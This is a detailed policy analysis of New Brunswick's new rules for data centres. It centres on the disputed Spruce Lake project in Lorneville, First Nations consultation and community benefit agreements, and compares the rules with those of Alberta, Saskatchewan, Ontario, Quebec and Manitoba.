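Municipalities can refuse to rezone land, though Saint John has already given up that chance at Spruce Lake. Rural districts, the parts of New Brunswick outside any municipality, are in a weaker position because the provincial government runs them with advice from elected local committees. Unless the amendments assign the assessment to those committees, the province could assess a project on behalf of residents after its own agency had recruited the developer.

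Lorneville has no council of its own, so the "local government" that would assess the data centre is the City of Saint John, whose council voted unanimously to expand the industrial park. Greg Norton, a councillor for the area, called the data centre a welcome proposal when Leger reported on it in October 2025. Lorneville residents are fighting the city's decision in court, and the amendments would give the city more power.

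Some opponents would rather scare off investors. NB Media Co-op's *‘Visible, strong, consistent, persistent opposition’* (2026) reports that Mike Balkwill of the Small Change Fund, a charity that helps grassroots groups raise funds, told a meeting in Saint John that investors go where nobody objects. This approach could work against a developer that still needs lenders and a customer, as Beacon apparently does. But it is an unreliable substitute for a legal right because it favours communities with the time and energy to protest for years.

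### How a community benefit agreement works

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which the developer promises money, jobs, training or limits on nuisance, and the community usually offers cooperation or public support in return. A council has to be careful about what it offers, because Canadian courts generally don't let councils sign away their future votes on zoning.

At a public meeting in November 2025, VoltaGrid's chief executive, Nathan Ough, told Lorneville residents that the company would use no water except in the toilets, saying "I will commit to it in stone" (Allan, 2025, *Proposed AI data centre in Saint John faces scrutiny at open house*). The developers' environmental documents later allowed for a small amount of water to fill and top up the cooling system. Residents would probably have had no legal remedy for this additional use, so a contract would have to provide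 one.

An enforceable version of the promise would name the company bound by it and cap cooling water at, say, 20 cubic metres a year after the first fill. It would require a meter that the city could read, and it would set a payment for every cubic metre over the cap. It would also bind anyone who later bought the data centre. A bank guarantee should back the payments, as it should in a power supply contract.

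Who signs an agreement matters as much as its wording, because normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If Saint John signed an agreement with Beacon and later chose not to enforce it when a household's well ran dry, the household might have no claim under the agreement. Lorneville would be better protected if an incorporated residents' association also signed, or if the developer paid into a trust that could spend money only in Lorneville.

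#### Bargaining without the right to refuse

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a site is worth $50 million more to a developer than the next-best site, and that building there would do $20 million of harm to the community. If the community could refuse, it would want at least $20 million and the developer would pay up to $50 million, so they would probably settle in between. If the community can't refuse, the developer can build without paying it anything, so the community is better off accepting $1 million than holding out, even though the harm is still $20 million.

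In practice, a developer might pay more than that to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. But a community that can only bargain depends on the developer's wish for goodwill, which is likely to weaken once construction starts.

The policy could restore some of the missing leverage. A project must meet all the requirements, so a council or First Nation could block one by declining to sign if a signed agreement is required, but not if a reasonable offer is enough. EconoTimes' wording fits the second reading better, because the agreements support a developer's commitments, and a developer that promised little might have little to sign. The government should clarify which it requires before negotiations begin.

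Even the weaker reading improves on the commitments Ottawa obtained from the industry. In CP24's *Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback* (2026), federal minister Evan Solomon argued that those commitments have value even if companies aren't legally required to follow them. They may influence a company that cares about its reputation, but a resident can't enforce them in court.

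Communities also need money to negotiate well. A benefit concert in October raised more than $6,000 for Save Lorneville, the residents' group opposing the project, according to NB Media Co-op's *Volunteers organize community benefit concert to fight AI data centre* (2026). That would pay for perhaps two days of a good lawyer's time, and the group would also need an engineer to check claims about water, noise and air. EconoTimes mentions no funding for such help in the policy. The government could require developers to pay for independent advisers chosen by the community.

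### The duty to consult First Nations

Section 35 of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982 protects Aboriginal and treaty rights. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Crown, meaning the government, has a duty to consult when it knows of such a right, or a credible claim to one, and is considering a decision that might harm it.

How much the government must consult a First Nation depends on the strength of the First Nation's claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. Notice and a chance to comment may be enough when the claim is weak and the effect is minor, but a strong claim and a serious effect can require long discussions and changes to the project. The duty to consult does not give First Nations a general veto, but a court can cancel an approval if the government failed to consult properly. The reported details of the policy include no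 comparable remedy for municipalities.

The government has the duty to consult First Nations. It can ask a developer to hold meetings and collect information, but it remains responsible for whether the consultation was adequate. The policy's engagement test applies to the developer. Beacon could therefore sign a generous agreement with one First Nation and still lose its approval in court because the province had not consulted another. Careful consultation by the province also would not excuse a developer that had ignored its neighbours.

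New Brunswick already has rules on engaging both communities and First Nations. The Government of New Brunswick's *Duty to Consult Policy* (2011) covers what triggers the duty to consult First Nations and who is responsible for what. In a response to a request for a federal assessment, the New Brunswick Department of the Environment and Local Government explained that the provincial environmental impact assessment (EIA) always requires some engagement with First Nations, though the form depends on whether the duty applies. It added that developers must consult the public before either kind of EIA authorization, but the government must run its own public consultation only for the kind called an EIA Approval. A separate wetland permit requires no consultation.

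The policy's test could be most useful where officials decide that the constitutional duty to consult doesn't apply. This has already happened with another proposed Beacon project, in Alberta, where the provincial consultation office confirmed that no consultation was necessary because the project was on private land with no identified traditional use. In its *Comments on the IPD for Beacon AI Centers Heartland Project* (2026), the Ermineskin Cree Nation disputed this reading of the law and complained that Beacon had held one introductory meeting with it and offered no money to help it take part. One meeting isn't damning at that early stage, but New Brunswick officials should ask what Beacon did next. Under New Brunswick's policy, a developer would apparently have to engage with First Nations even on private land.

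#### What First Nations have said

Saint John lies in the traditional territory of the Wolastoqey, and the Peskotomuhkati have ties to the coast nearby. The Mi'kmaq live mainly in the east and north of the province. All three peoples made peace and friendship treaties with Britain in the 1700s that did not surrender their land, which is one reason governments in New Brunswick have to take their land claims seriously.

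Neither EconoTimes' account of the policy nor The Narwhal's long report on Lorneville quotes a Wolastoqey, Peskotomuhkati or Mi'kmaw government. Ron Tremblay, who spoke about water at the June protest that CHCO-TV covered, represents the traditional Grand Council. The council is separate from the elected chiefs of the Wolastoqey First Nations, so his remarks don't establish their position on Spruce Lake.

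However, those chiefs have taken a firm position on land. In a statement on a different dispute, the Wolastoqi Chiefs (2026) objected to learning from a news report about a proposed exchange of conservation land with the forestry company J.D. Irving. They said any transfer of Crown land affects Aboriginal title and treaty rights and triggers the duty to consult. The same argument would apply at Spruce Lake if any part of the site is Crown land. The province expropriated much of the area in the 1970s, so officials should publish who owns each parcel now.

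Wark (2025), in *Mi’gmaq chiefs say gas plant can’t proceed without Indigenous-led impact assessment*, reported that the chiefs of nine Mi'kmaw First Nations objected to the planned Tantramar gas plant going ahead without a rigorous, Mi'kmaw-led study of its effect on their rights. Although their demand is not about data centres, it affects them because a successful legal challenge to the plant would leave NB Power with less electricity to offer new customers.

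### What happened in Lorneville

Many Lorneville residents distrusted government promises long before they heard of Beacon. In the 1970s the province expropriated 3,600 hectares along the coast for an industrial project, but only one power plant was built. Residents told The Narwhal that the government had promised to return the land if the project failed, but never did. Cecil McCavour said his family, which has fished there since the 1840s, lost hundreds of acres. A dump came later, and residents worried that its poor lining was letting contaminants into the groundwater.

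The current dispute began in July 2024. The table compares what officials and companies were doing with what residents knew. Most of the dates come from The Narwhal's report and the government emails it is based on.

| Date | Officials and companies | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A consultant for the province proposes clearing 110 hectares for industry | Receive letters about the plan in envelopes with no return address |
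| October 2024 | Opportunities New Brunswick suggests Lorneville to a data centre company | Know of no possible tenant |
| November 2024 | Beacon has asked NB Power to study its request for electricity | Still know of no possible tenant |
| May 2025 | Officials complain to one another that NB Power is slow to answer | Speak against the expansion at council meetings |
| October 2025 | Beacon and VoltaGrid announce the project | Hear of the data centre for the first time |

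After the first objections in 2024, the city paused the expansion and set up a task force where residents and officials were supposed to work through their concerns. Talks about a data centre had started before the task force first met, but nobody told residents which industries might come. The task force could only discuss an industrial park in general, while some officials had a much more specific idea of what might go there.

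Officials also said they wanted "green and clean" businesses. Lauren Smith, a resident who helped organize the benefit concert, remembers hearing that it would be the greenest industrial park in North America. The officials may have been sincere, since a data centre that takes all its power from the grid emits little on its own site, and the 2024 emails The Narwhal describes don't mention a gas plant. But once the first tenant planned to burn gas around the clock, the city should have explained why its earlier description no longer applied.

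Before voting, council held three sessions of hearings and received a petition with more than 4,000 signatures. NB Media Co-op counted 75 residents speaking against the expansion and two in favour, while The Narwhal counted three in favour. The Narwhal dates the vote to May 2025, NB Media Co-op dates it to June, and Leger dates the rezoning to July. A by-law needs several readings, so these accounts may describe different steps of the same decision.

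One of the supporters was Andrew Beckett, the chief executive of Envision Saint John, the city's business development agency. In May 2025 the general manager of Saint John Industrial Parks wrote to officials at Envision and Opportunities New Brunswick that "nothing will proceed" without a commitment for power. So at least some people at Envision knew about a likely tenant around the time of the hearings. The emails as reported don't show whether Beckett or any of the councillors did. If they did, they debated the proposal with information the public didn't have.

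#### The court challenge

Three residents, Chris Watson, Adam Wilkins and Shayne Galbraith, asked a court to review the rezoning. Judge Kathryn Gregory heard the case over three days in early September 2026 and had not released her decision as of 4 November.

The residents argue that the process was unfair because some councillors had already made up their minds. This is difficult to prove because Canadian law allows councillors to hold strong opinions before a vote, and a challenger normally has to show that no argument could have changed their minds. The residents also argue that council did not reasonably apply constraints in the city's municipal plan and policies. Jonathan O'Kane replied for the city that council had responded to citizens' opposition, and the pause and the task force are some evidence of that.

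If the residents win, the matter would probably go back to council, which could vote the same way again after a fairer process. The residents would still benefit, because the city would regain the power to refuse. The council has also changed slightly since the first vote. In May 2026 voters elected Sherri Colwell-McCavour, a Lorneville resident who had vocally opposed the project.

#### The two open houses

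Residents have twice turned an informal open house held by Beacon and VoltaGrid into a public meeting. On 5 November 2025, about 100 people sat facing Ough and Joseph Shovlin of Beacon and questioned them as a group, according to Tiwari (2025) in *Saint John residents turn data open house into town hall*. The two men answered for more than two hours, and Allan reports that some residents appreciated the chance to ask questions.

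Exactly a year later, about 250 people came, but Ough did not attend. The companies had planned one-on-one conversations and comment sheets. NB Media Co-op's *Lorneville data centre opponents turn company open house into protest town hall* (2026) describes how Save Lorneville took over the room and ran its own town hall while company and government officials watched. Wilkins dismissed the event as a box for the companies to tick, since the EIA rules require them to show that they have consulted the community. The planned format partly supports his criticism, because in one-on-one conversations nobody hears the answers other people get, and a company can later report how many people attended without recording what they asked.

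Wilkins also said that residents had received no answers since the 2025 meeting. That seems too strong, because the developers' environmental documents estimate how much water the cooling system would need and describe the kinds of chemicals in it. But Leah Alexander, who asked about water in 2025 and again in 2026, still wanted to know exactly which chemicals the companies would use, how often they would flush the system and where the waste would go. She said the companies had called the chemicals proprietary. She also pointed to an apparent leak at a 60 MW data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, which also has a closed loop.

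The companies could answer most of this in a few pages without revealing trade secrets. Officials applying the policy could ask for a public list of every question raised, with the answer and any resulting change to the plans. The developers' engagement would be hard to call meaningful if they still had no answer to Alexander's question about waste a year after she raised it.

### The second proposal and disclosure

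In October 2026 Watson learned from correspondence that Opportunities New Brunswick had released under right-to-information law that another company wanted to build a data centre in his area. He told The Canadian Press that this was "not surprising" but "just deeply disappointing". In his view, the province was considering proposals without telling the people they would affect most, and was scrambling to review them without adequate rules.

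Ridder reported that Megan Mitton had asked earlier that month which communities the proposals could affect, and there is still no public list. EconoTimes' account of the policy mentions no requirement for the government or NB Power to publish one.

The duty to engage "throughout a project's development" might require developers to disclose projects earlier, depending on when development begins. If it begins with the request for electricity, Beacon would have had to approach Lorneville by November 2024, about 11 months before residents heard of the project. If it begins with registration for the EIA, Beacon could have waited until April 2026. The planned rule that large data centres must register would make them public at registration, when a company has usually settled on a site and a design.

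Some secrecy is justified, but mostly for names and exact addresses. Developers compete for sites, and landowners raise their prices when they learn that a large buyer is interested. Many early proposals also come to nothing, so publishing every inquiry could alarm towns that no company will ever choose. NB Power could still publish the size and date of each request and the nearest community, which would answer Mitton's question and alert residents to requests near them.

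The government again replies that its reviews are strict. Luke Randall, the minister for Opportunities New Brunswick, told The Narwhal that such projects will proceed only if they deliver clear economic value and meet environmental expectations. Ough, speaking for the companies, told residents in 2025 that everything on the site would meet the highest standard they could physically build to. Neither response answers Watson's complaint that residents had to file information requests to learn what their government was discussing. The province could address this by requiring NB Power to notify the local council, and any First Nation whose territory includes the site, within 30 days of a data centre's application.

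## How the rules compare with those of other provinces

Provinces control most of Canada's electricity supply and land-use planning, so the rules for data centres differ across the country. New Brunswick's policy, as written, is among the more demanding because a project has to meet every requirement, but it contains fewer specific figures than the rules in Alberta or Quebec. The table is current to early December 2026, except for Ontario's row, which comes from an August consultation.

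| Province | Legal force | Size threshold | Who supplies the power | Distance from homes | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Brunswick | Policy; supporting laws planned | None reported | The grid, if existing customers benefit | None reported | Province, though a council can refuse a rezoning |
| Alberta | Regulation on grid connection; Bill 42 passed but awaiting proclamation | 75 MW for grid connection; 10 MW planned under Bill 42 | Priority for developers with their own generation | 600 metres planned | Provincial regulator, once Bill 42 is in force |
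| Saskatchewan | Policy framework | None reported | The developer | Left to municipalities | Province, with land use left to municipalities |
| Manitoba | The premier's refusal of one project | None announced | No rule announced | None announced | Province |
| Ontario | Statute passed; detailed regulation pending | Awaiting the regulation | The grid at full cost, or the developer | None in the draft | Province |
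| Quebec | Statute | 5 MW | The grid, with a higher rate proposed | None in the connection rule | Provincial minister |

### Legal force

Quebec has the firmest rule. Since 2023, its law has required a minister's authorization before Hydro-Québec, the provincially owned utility, connects a new customer of 5 MW or more. Ontario's government also makes the final decision on which large customers may connect, according to its *Data Centre Playbook* (2026), but a future regulation will set the size at which a data centre needs approval. The playbook was a draft in August, with a final version due in the fall. New Brunswick wants similar control through its planned changes to the Electricity Act.

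Alberta's government introduced Bill 42 on 18 November, the day before New Brunswick announced its policy, and the legislature passed the bill on 1 December. Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta passes data centre bill as debate over electricity costs continues* (2026) reports that the data centre provisions will not take effect until they are proclaimed. Regulations will also have to set the main numbers, including the 10 MW threshold and the 600-metre distance from homes. MacPherson (2026), in *Alberta's ‘Raise the Bar’ Data Centre Promises Missing from New Bill*, found that the bill left out almost all the specific protections provincial leaders had promised.

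Leaving numbers to binding regulations is common, but it means cabinet could later cut 600 metres to 300 without a vote in the legislature. For now, a family living beside a proposed site in Alberta has only a government promise, much like a family in Lorneville. If cabinet writes the regulation and proclaims the provisions, the Alberta family will have a rule that a court could enforce.

Saskatchewan's framework, announced on 27 August 2026, is closer to New Brunswick's policy. It has six principles and no statute of its own. Ottawa released its Responsible Data Centre Development Principles at about the same time. HCAMag's *Ottawa announces Canada’s Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* told readers that developers "must now meet" five national standards, which overstates their force. The law firm Blakes points out that the federal principles create no new approvals or requirements.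 They ask developers to:

- create lasting benefits for communities and Indigenous rights holders;
- keep project costs off other people's electricity bills and protect the grid;
- minimize and report water use and environmental effects;
- be open about local effects and respect local approvals;
- bring strategic value to Canada.

In the University of Ottawa's *Canada announces new framework around data centre projects*, engineering professor Javad Fattahi called the announcement "everything and nothing" because it did not explain how to put the principles into practice. New Brunswick's policy addresses most of the same issues and goes further, since a province can refuse a project that does not meet its requirements.

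### Size thresholds and Maine's moratorium

New Brunswick's policy covers every proposed data centre. Read literally, it would require the developer of even a small server building in Moncton to show a benefit to NB Power's customers. Officials would probably treat such a project leniently, but with a size threshold they wouldn't need to make exceptions.

A threshold can also encourage developers to split one large project into several small ones. Alberta's Data Centre Regulation, issued in June 2026, partly addresses this problem and covers data centres of 75 MW or more. *Connecting Data Centres to the Grid* (Slipp, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the grid operator can count several data centres on the same or adjacent land as one. New Brunswick could copy this rule when it defines the "large" data centres that must register for an environmental assessment. The rule would be less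 useful against small projects scattered across a province. Heather Sweet, an opposition critic, raised that concern about electricity costs in Alberta.

In spring 2026, the legislature of the neighbouring American state of Maine voted to halt data centres of more than 20 MW until November 2027 and to set up a council to study their effects, according to CBC News' *Maine lawmakers want to pause data-centre projects*. The governor vetoed the bill, so the halt never took effect.

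Megan Mitton's motion in New Brunswick would have ended the pause when the legislature passed a law, whereas Maine's bill set an end date. Developers can plan around a date, but it might arrive before the rules are ready. Mitton's motion would have guaranteed that the rules came first, though a slow government could have kept the pause going for years.

### Who supplies the power

Saskatchewan has the simplest rule. Jeremy Harrison, the minister responsible, said that new data centres will have to produce their own power at their own cost, BNN Bloomberg reported. He made the announcement at Bell Canada's site near Regina, which will take 300 MW from SaskPower, the provincial utility. Harrison called that project unique because SaskPower was able to supply it, so the rule will first apply to the more than 30 applications still under consideration. Blakes notes that SaskPower has the exclusive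 right to supply electricity in the province. The government may have to relax that right before developers can produce their own power.

Alberta leaves developers more choice. Its June regulation favours "tethered" data centres, which have a dedicated power plant able to meet their maximum demand. A "bridged" data centre can draw on the grid for up to three years while it arranges its own supply, and bridged projects share a total of 1,600 MW. When electricity runs short, the grid operator cuts off bridged data centres before tethered ones, and both before other customers.

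The Spruce Lake project would not qualify as tethered in Alberta, because its gas plant could supply only about half of its power. It might get the other 200 MW as a bridged project, but only temporarily. Under Saskatchewan's rule, it would need its own source for all 390 MW from the start. If it used more of the same gas engines, on-site emissions would roughly double. The overall increase would be smaller if NB Power would otherwise have burned gas to supply the 200 MW. The larger plant would also pass the 200 MW threshold for a federal impact assessment.

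A self-supply rule can protect ratepayers while making the climate problem worse. *Statement from Stephen Legault* objects that nearly every large proposal in Alberta comes with a new gas plant, and that the province's fee on large data centres applies only to those connected to the public grid. If so, Alberta rewards developers for staying off the grid but doesn't require the power they use instead to be clean.

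New Brunswick's first requirement, that a data centre benefit existing customers, could rule out the kind of project that Saskatchewan demands. A data centre that took no electricity from NB Power would pay nothing towards the utility's fixed costs, so it would have trouble showing such a benefit. It might still qualify if the developer sold spare power to the grid or officials decided that the requirement didn't apply. The government should clarify this, because Spruce Lake's developers could reasonably ask whether generating more of their own power would help or hurt their case.

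Ontario and Quebec rely more on price. Under Ontario's draft, data centres should pay the full cost of their electricity and of the plants and lines they need. The province also proposed a separate rate class for new data centres above 1 MW, which would exclude them from the Industrial Conservation Initiative, a programme that lowers large customers' bills when they use less at peak times. Excluding them would recover more money but remove one reason for them to cut their demand on peak days.

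Quebec is considering charging new data centres above 5 MW 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. Slipp and colleagues call this a rate increase, but 13 cents is probably the full price, since they also say it is almost twice what other large industrial customers pay. In the earlier illustration, a 200 MW customer paid $131 million a year and left other customers $21 million worse off when NB Power had to add winter capacity. At 13 cents, it would pay about $205 million and leave them $53 million better off. A published price like this would make the ratepayer test much easier to apply, although some developers would go elsewhere.

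British Columbia sets an advance limit on the total power it will supply to data centres, with developers competing for up to 400 MW of renewable power. EconoTimes describes no such limit in New Brunswick's policy.

### Distance from homes and farmland

Alberta is the only province in the table with a planned minimum distance between data centres and homes. The Government of Alberta's *New restrictions on data centres* (2026) says that data centres of 10 MW or more could not go within 600 metres of a home. They also could not go on irrigated land or the province's best farmland. The farmland rule would protect about 14 million acres, more than three-quarters the size of New Brunswick.

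A 600-metre rule would matter in Lorneville, where, according to Chris Watson, most homes are within 150 metres of land rezoned for heavy industry. An engine would be about 12 decibels quieter at 600 metres than at 150, or less than half as loud. The developers might be able to keep the engines and buildings on the site and still 600 metres from homes, but they would have to show this on a map, which New Brunswick's policy apparently doesn't require.

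Alberta's government says municipalities could set different distances where their planning supports it, while Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta proposes 600-metre buffer for large data centres* (2026) says municipalities would have to go through the Alberta Utilities Commission, the provincial regulator. A fixed distance is a rough measure because it treats a quiet 10 MW building and a site with 50 gas engines the same way, though Alberta's existing noise limits would still apply and partly offset this.

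Alberta also plans a water standard meant to bring water use for cooling close to zero, and it would raise the maximum corporate fine for serious contamination to $6 million. Spruce Lake's closed cooling loop would probably meet the water standard. Another planned rule would require data centres to be designed so that greenhouses, industry or homes can use their excess heat. Spruce Lake would have more trouble meeting that rule because its developers intend to release the heat into the air.

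### Who has the final say

Before Bill 42, Alberta's municipalities decided where a data centre could go and reviewed its layout and distance from neighbours, according to the Government of Alberta's *Data centre approvals and oversight*. The bill makes the Alberta Utilities Commission the main regulator for data centres above the threshold. MacPherson describes this as shifting authority over approvals from municipalities to the province. The day before the bill appeared, Calgary's council had voted to work on its own land-use rules and a possible pause on applications. It was unclear how the city's rules would fit with the bill's.

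New Brunswick seems to be moving in the opposite direction from Alberta, since it plans to let local governments assess projects and negotiate benefits. But if its councils can only give an opinion, they will have less power than Alberta's councils had under that province's old system.

Saskatchewan leaves public consultation and land-use approval to its rural municipalities. Bell's data centre project reflects poorly on this arrangement. The province and Bell announced the project together in March 2026, while a rezoning application was before the council of the Rural Municipality of Sherwood. Most of the council resigned days later for unspecified reasons. CKOM reports that the province then appointed four members to restore a quorum, and the council approved the data centre in April. The new members' vote is weak evidence of local consent because the government that appointed them had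 already announced the project, though they may have judged it on its merits.

In Manitoba, Premier Wab Kinew rejected a hyperscale data centre project near Ile des Chênes, southeast of Winnipeg, in June 2026. Global News reported that Kinew thought the project's size, energy use and effect on the community outweighed its limited economic gains, and that he doubted demand for such large centres would last. He said Manitoba would still get more data centres.

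The developers, Jet.AI and Consensus Core Technologies, planned to run the site largely on gas turbines. Consensus Core's chief executive, Wayne Lloyd, replied that the site needed no power from the provincial grid and would bring well-paying jobs and millions of dollars a year in local taxes. His reply addresses a worry about the grid but not the environmental objection, and "significant" job creation is hard to weigh without a number.

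Federal support for more data centres was not enough to save the project. Global News reported that the federal government published an AI strategy on the same day, with plans for centres of at least 100 MW. A province can still refuse a data centre if it controls the land, the permits or the grid.

### What New Brunswick demands that others do not

New Brunswick asks for more on electricity than the other provinces, because it apparently requires data centre projects to lower household bills. Ontario wants other customers to bear none of a data centre's costs, and Alberta wants developers to pay for their own power infrastructure. A project that left household bills unchanged could pass under either of those approaches.

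New Brunswick's call for binding agreements is also unusual. Ontario's draft calls for "significant and meaningful" investment in communities, and Saskatchewan favours local workers and products but sets no minimum. Neither document requires a contract with the host community or First Nations. New Brunswick also makes technical and financial soundness a condition of approval. Saskatchewan looks for experienced operators, but Blakes found no specific standard for experience.

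Saskatchewan and Ontario go further than New Brunswick in favouring Canadian ownership. Saskatchewan's framework describes Canadian companies as "preferred partners". Headlines after Harrison's announcement said that new data centres had to be Canadian-owned, but Blakes could not tell whether this would be a strict requirement. Ontario also prefers Canadian owners and operators. New Brunswick's published economic criteria mention local and First Nations businesses but do not require a Canadian owner.

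Other provinces set numerical limits on several matters that New Brunswick leaves to officials. Alberta specifies how close a data centre may be to a house and how long it may rely on the grid before it has its own power. Quebec sets the size at which a minister must approve the connection, and British Columbia specifies how much power is available. A numerical limit can exclude a good project over a few metres, but a developer can check it before hiring consultants.

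### Do clear rules attract investors?

Mark Daley argues that published rules attract investors because they remove the risk of the rules changing halfway through a project, The Canadian Press reported.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on studies, land and engineering before the government makes a decision, and an approved project is worth $200 million before subtracting that cost. If the rules are vague and the chance of approval is 50%, applying is worth:

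*0.5 × $200 million − $50 million = $50 million on average*

Now suppose the rules are so clear that the developer can tell which projects will pass before spending anything. If half of them would pass, it spends money only on those:

*0.5 × ($200 million − $50 million) = $75 million on average*

Even if the clear rules allowed only 40% of projects, the average would be $60 million, still better than under the vague rules. This supports Daley's view that regulation can attract investment. It also shows that the benefit comes from being able to predict the decision, which a published policy doesn't necessarily make possible.

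New Brunswick's policy is clear about which projects it covers and that they must pass every test. Its planned registration rule should also be clear once the province defines "large". A developer can learn from these rules what to prepare, but little about whether the project will succeed.

The outcome depends mostly on judgment and bargaining. Two developers could disagree about whether $1 million a year is enough to meet the requirement to benefit ratepayers. Neither could know in advance what a council would want in a benefit agreement, or whether officials would accept a plan to address emissions. According to Davis, the province was planning in the summer to limit the number of projects, which would add another risk even for a project that passes.

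Alberta plans to exempt projects that have permits and are well into construction, whereas New Brunswick made no exception for proposals already under review. Alberta's exemption gives more protection to a company that has spent most of its money, but the province has not yet published the regulation that defines the qualifying stage. Spruce Lake would probably not qualify, since its developers were still waiting for environmental approval.

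The numbers of proposals give Daley's argument little support so far. Alberta had 70 under consideration when it introduced Bill 42, according to Global News' *Alberta proposes data centre buffer zone near homes*. Saskatchewan had more than 30 before it released its framework, and NB Power had 10 by the day of New Brunswick's announcement. Many developers were evidently willing to apply before the rules were settled. But applying costs little compared with construction, so the number of these companies that go on to borrow money and build will be a better test.

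Bell's data centre in Saskatchewan shows that a developer can also get certainty from a contract. Bell began building before the province had a framework, with SaskPower supplying the electricity. A signed supply contract can reassure a lender more than a policy can, because a government can rewrite a policy on its own. New Brunswick could offer such contracts too, but they would give certainty only to developers that had finished negotiating. A company still choosing between provinces would have to guess what terms it would get.

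Public opinion adds to the risk that rules will change. Global News cited an Angus Reid survey of about 1,800 Canadians in which 68% said they would oppose a large AI data centre near their home. A developer that met New Brunswick's current requirements could still face stricter ones under a new government. An investor might therefore be safer with a strict numerical limit that residents accept than with a flexible test they distrust.
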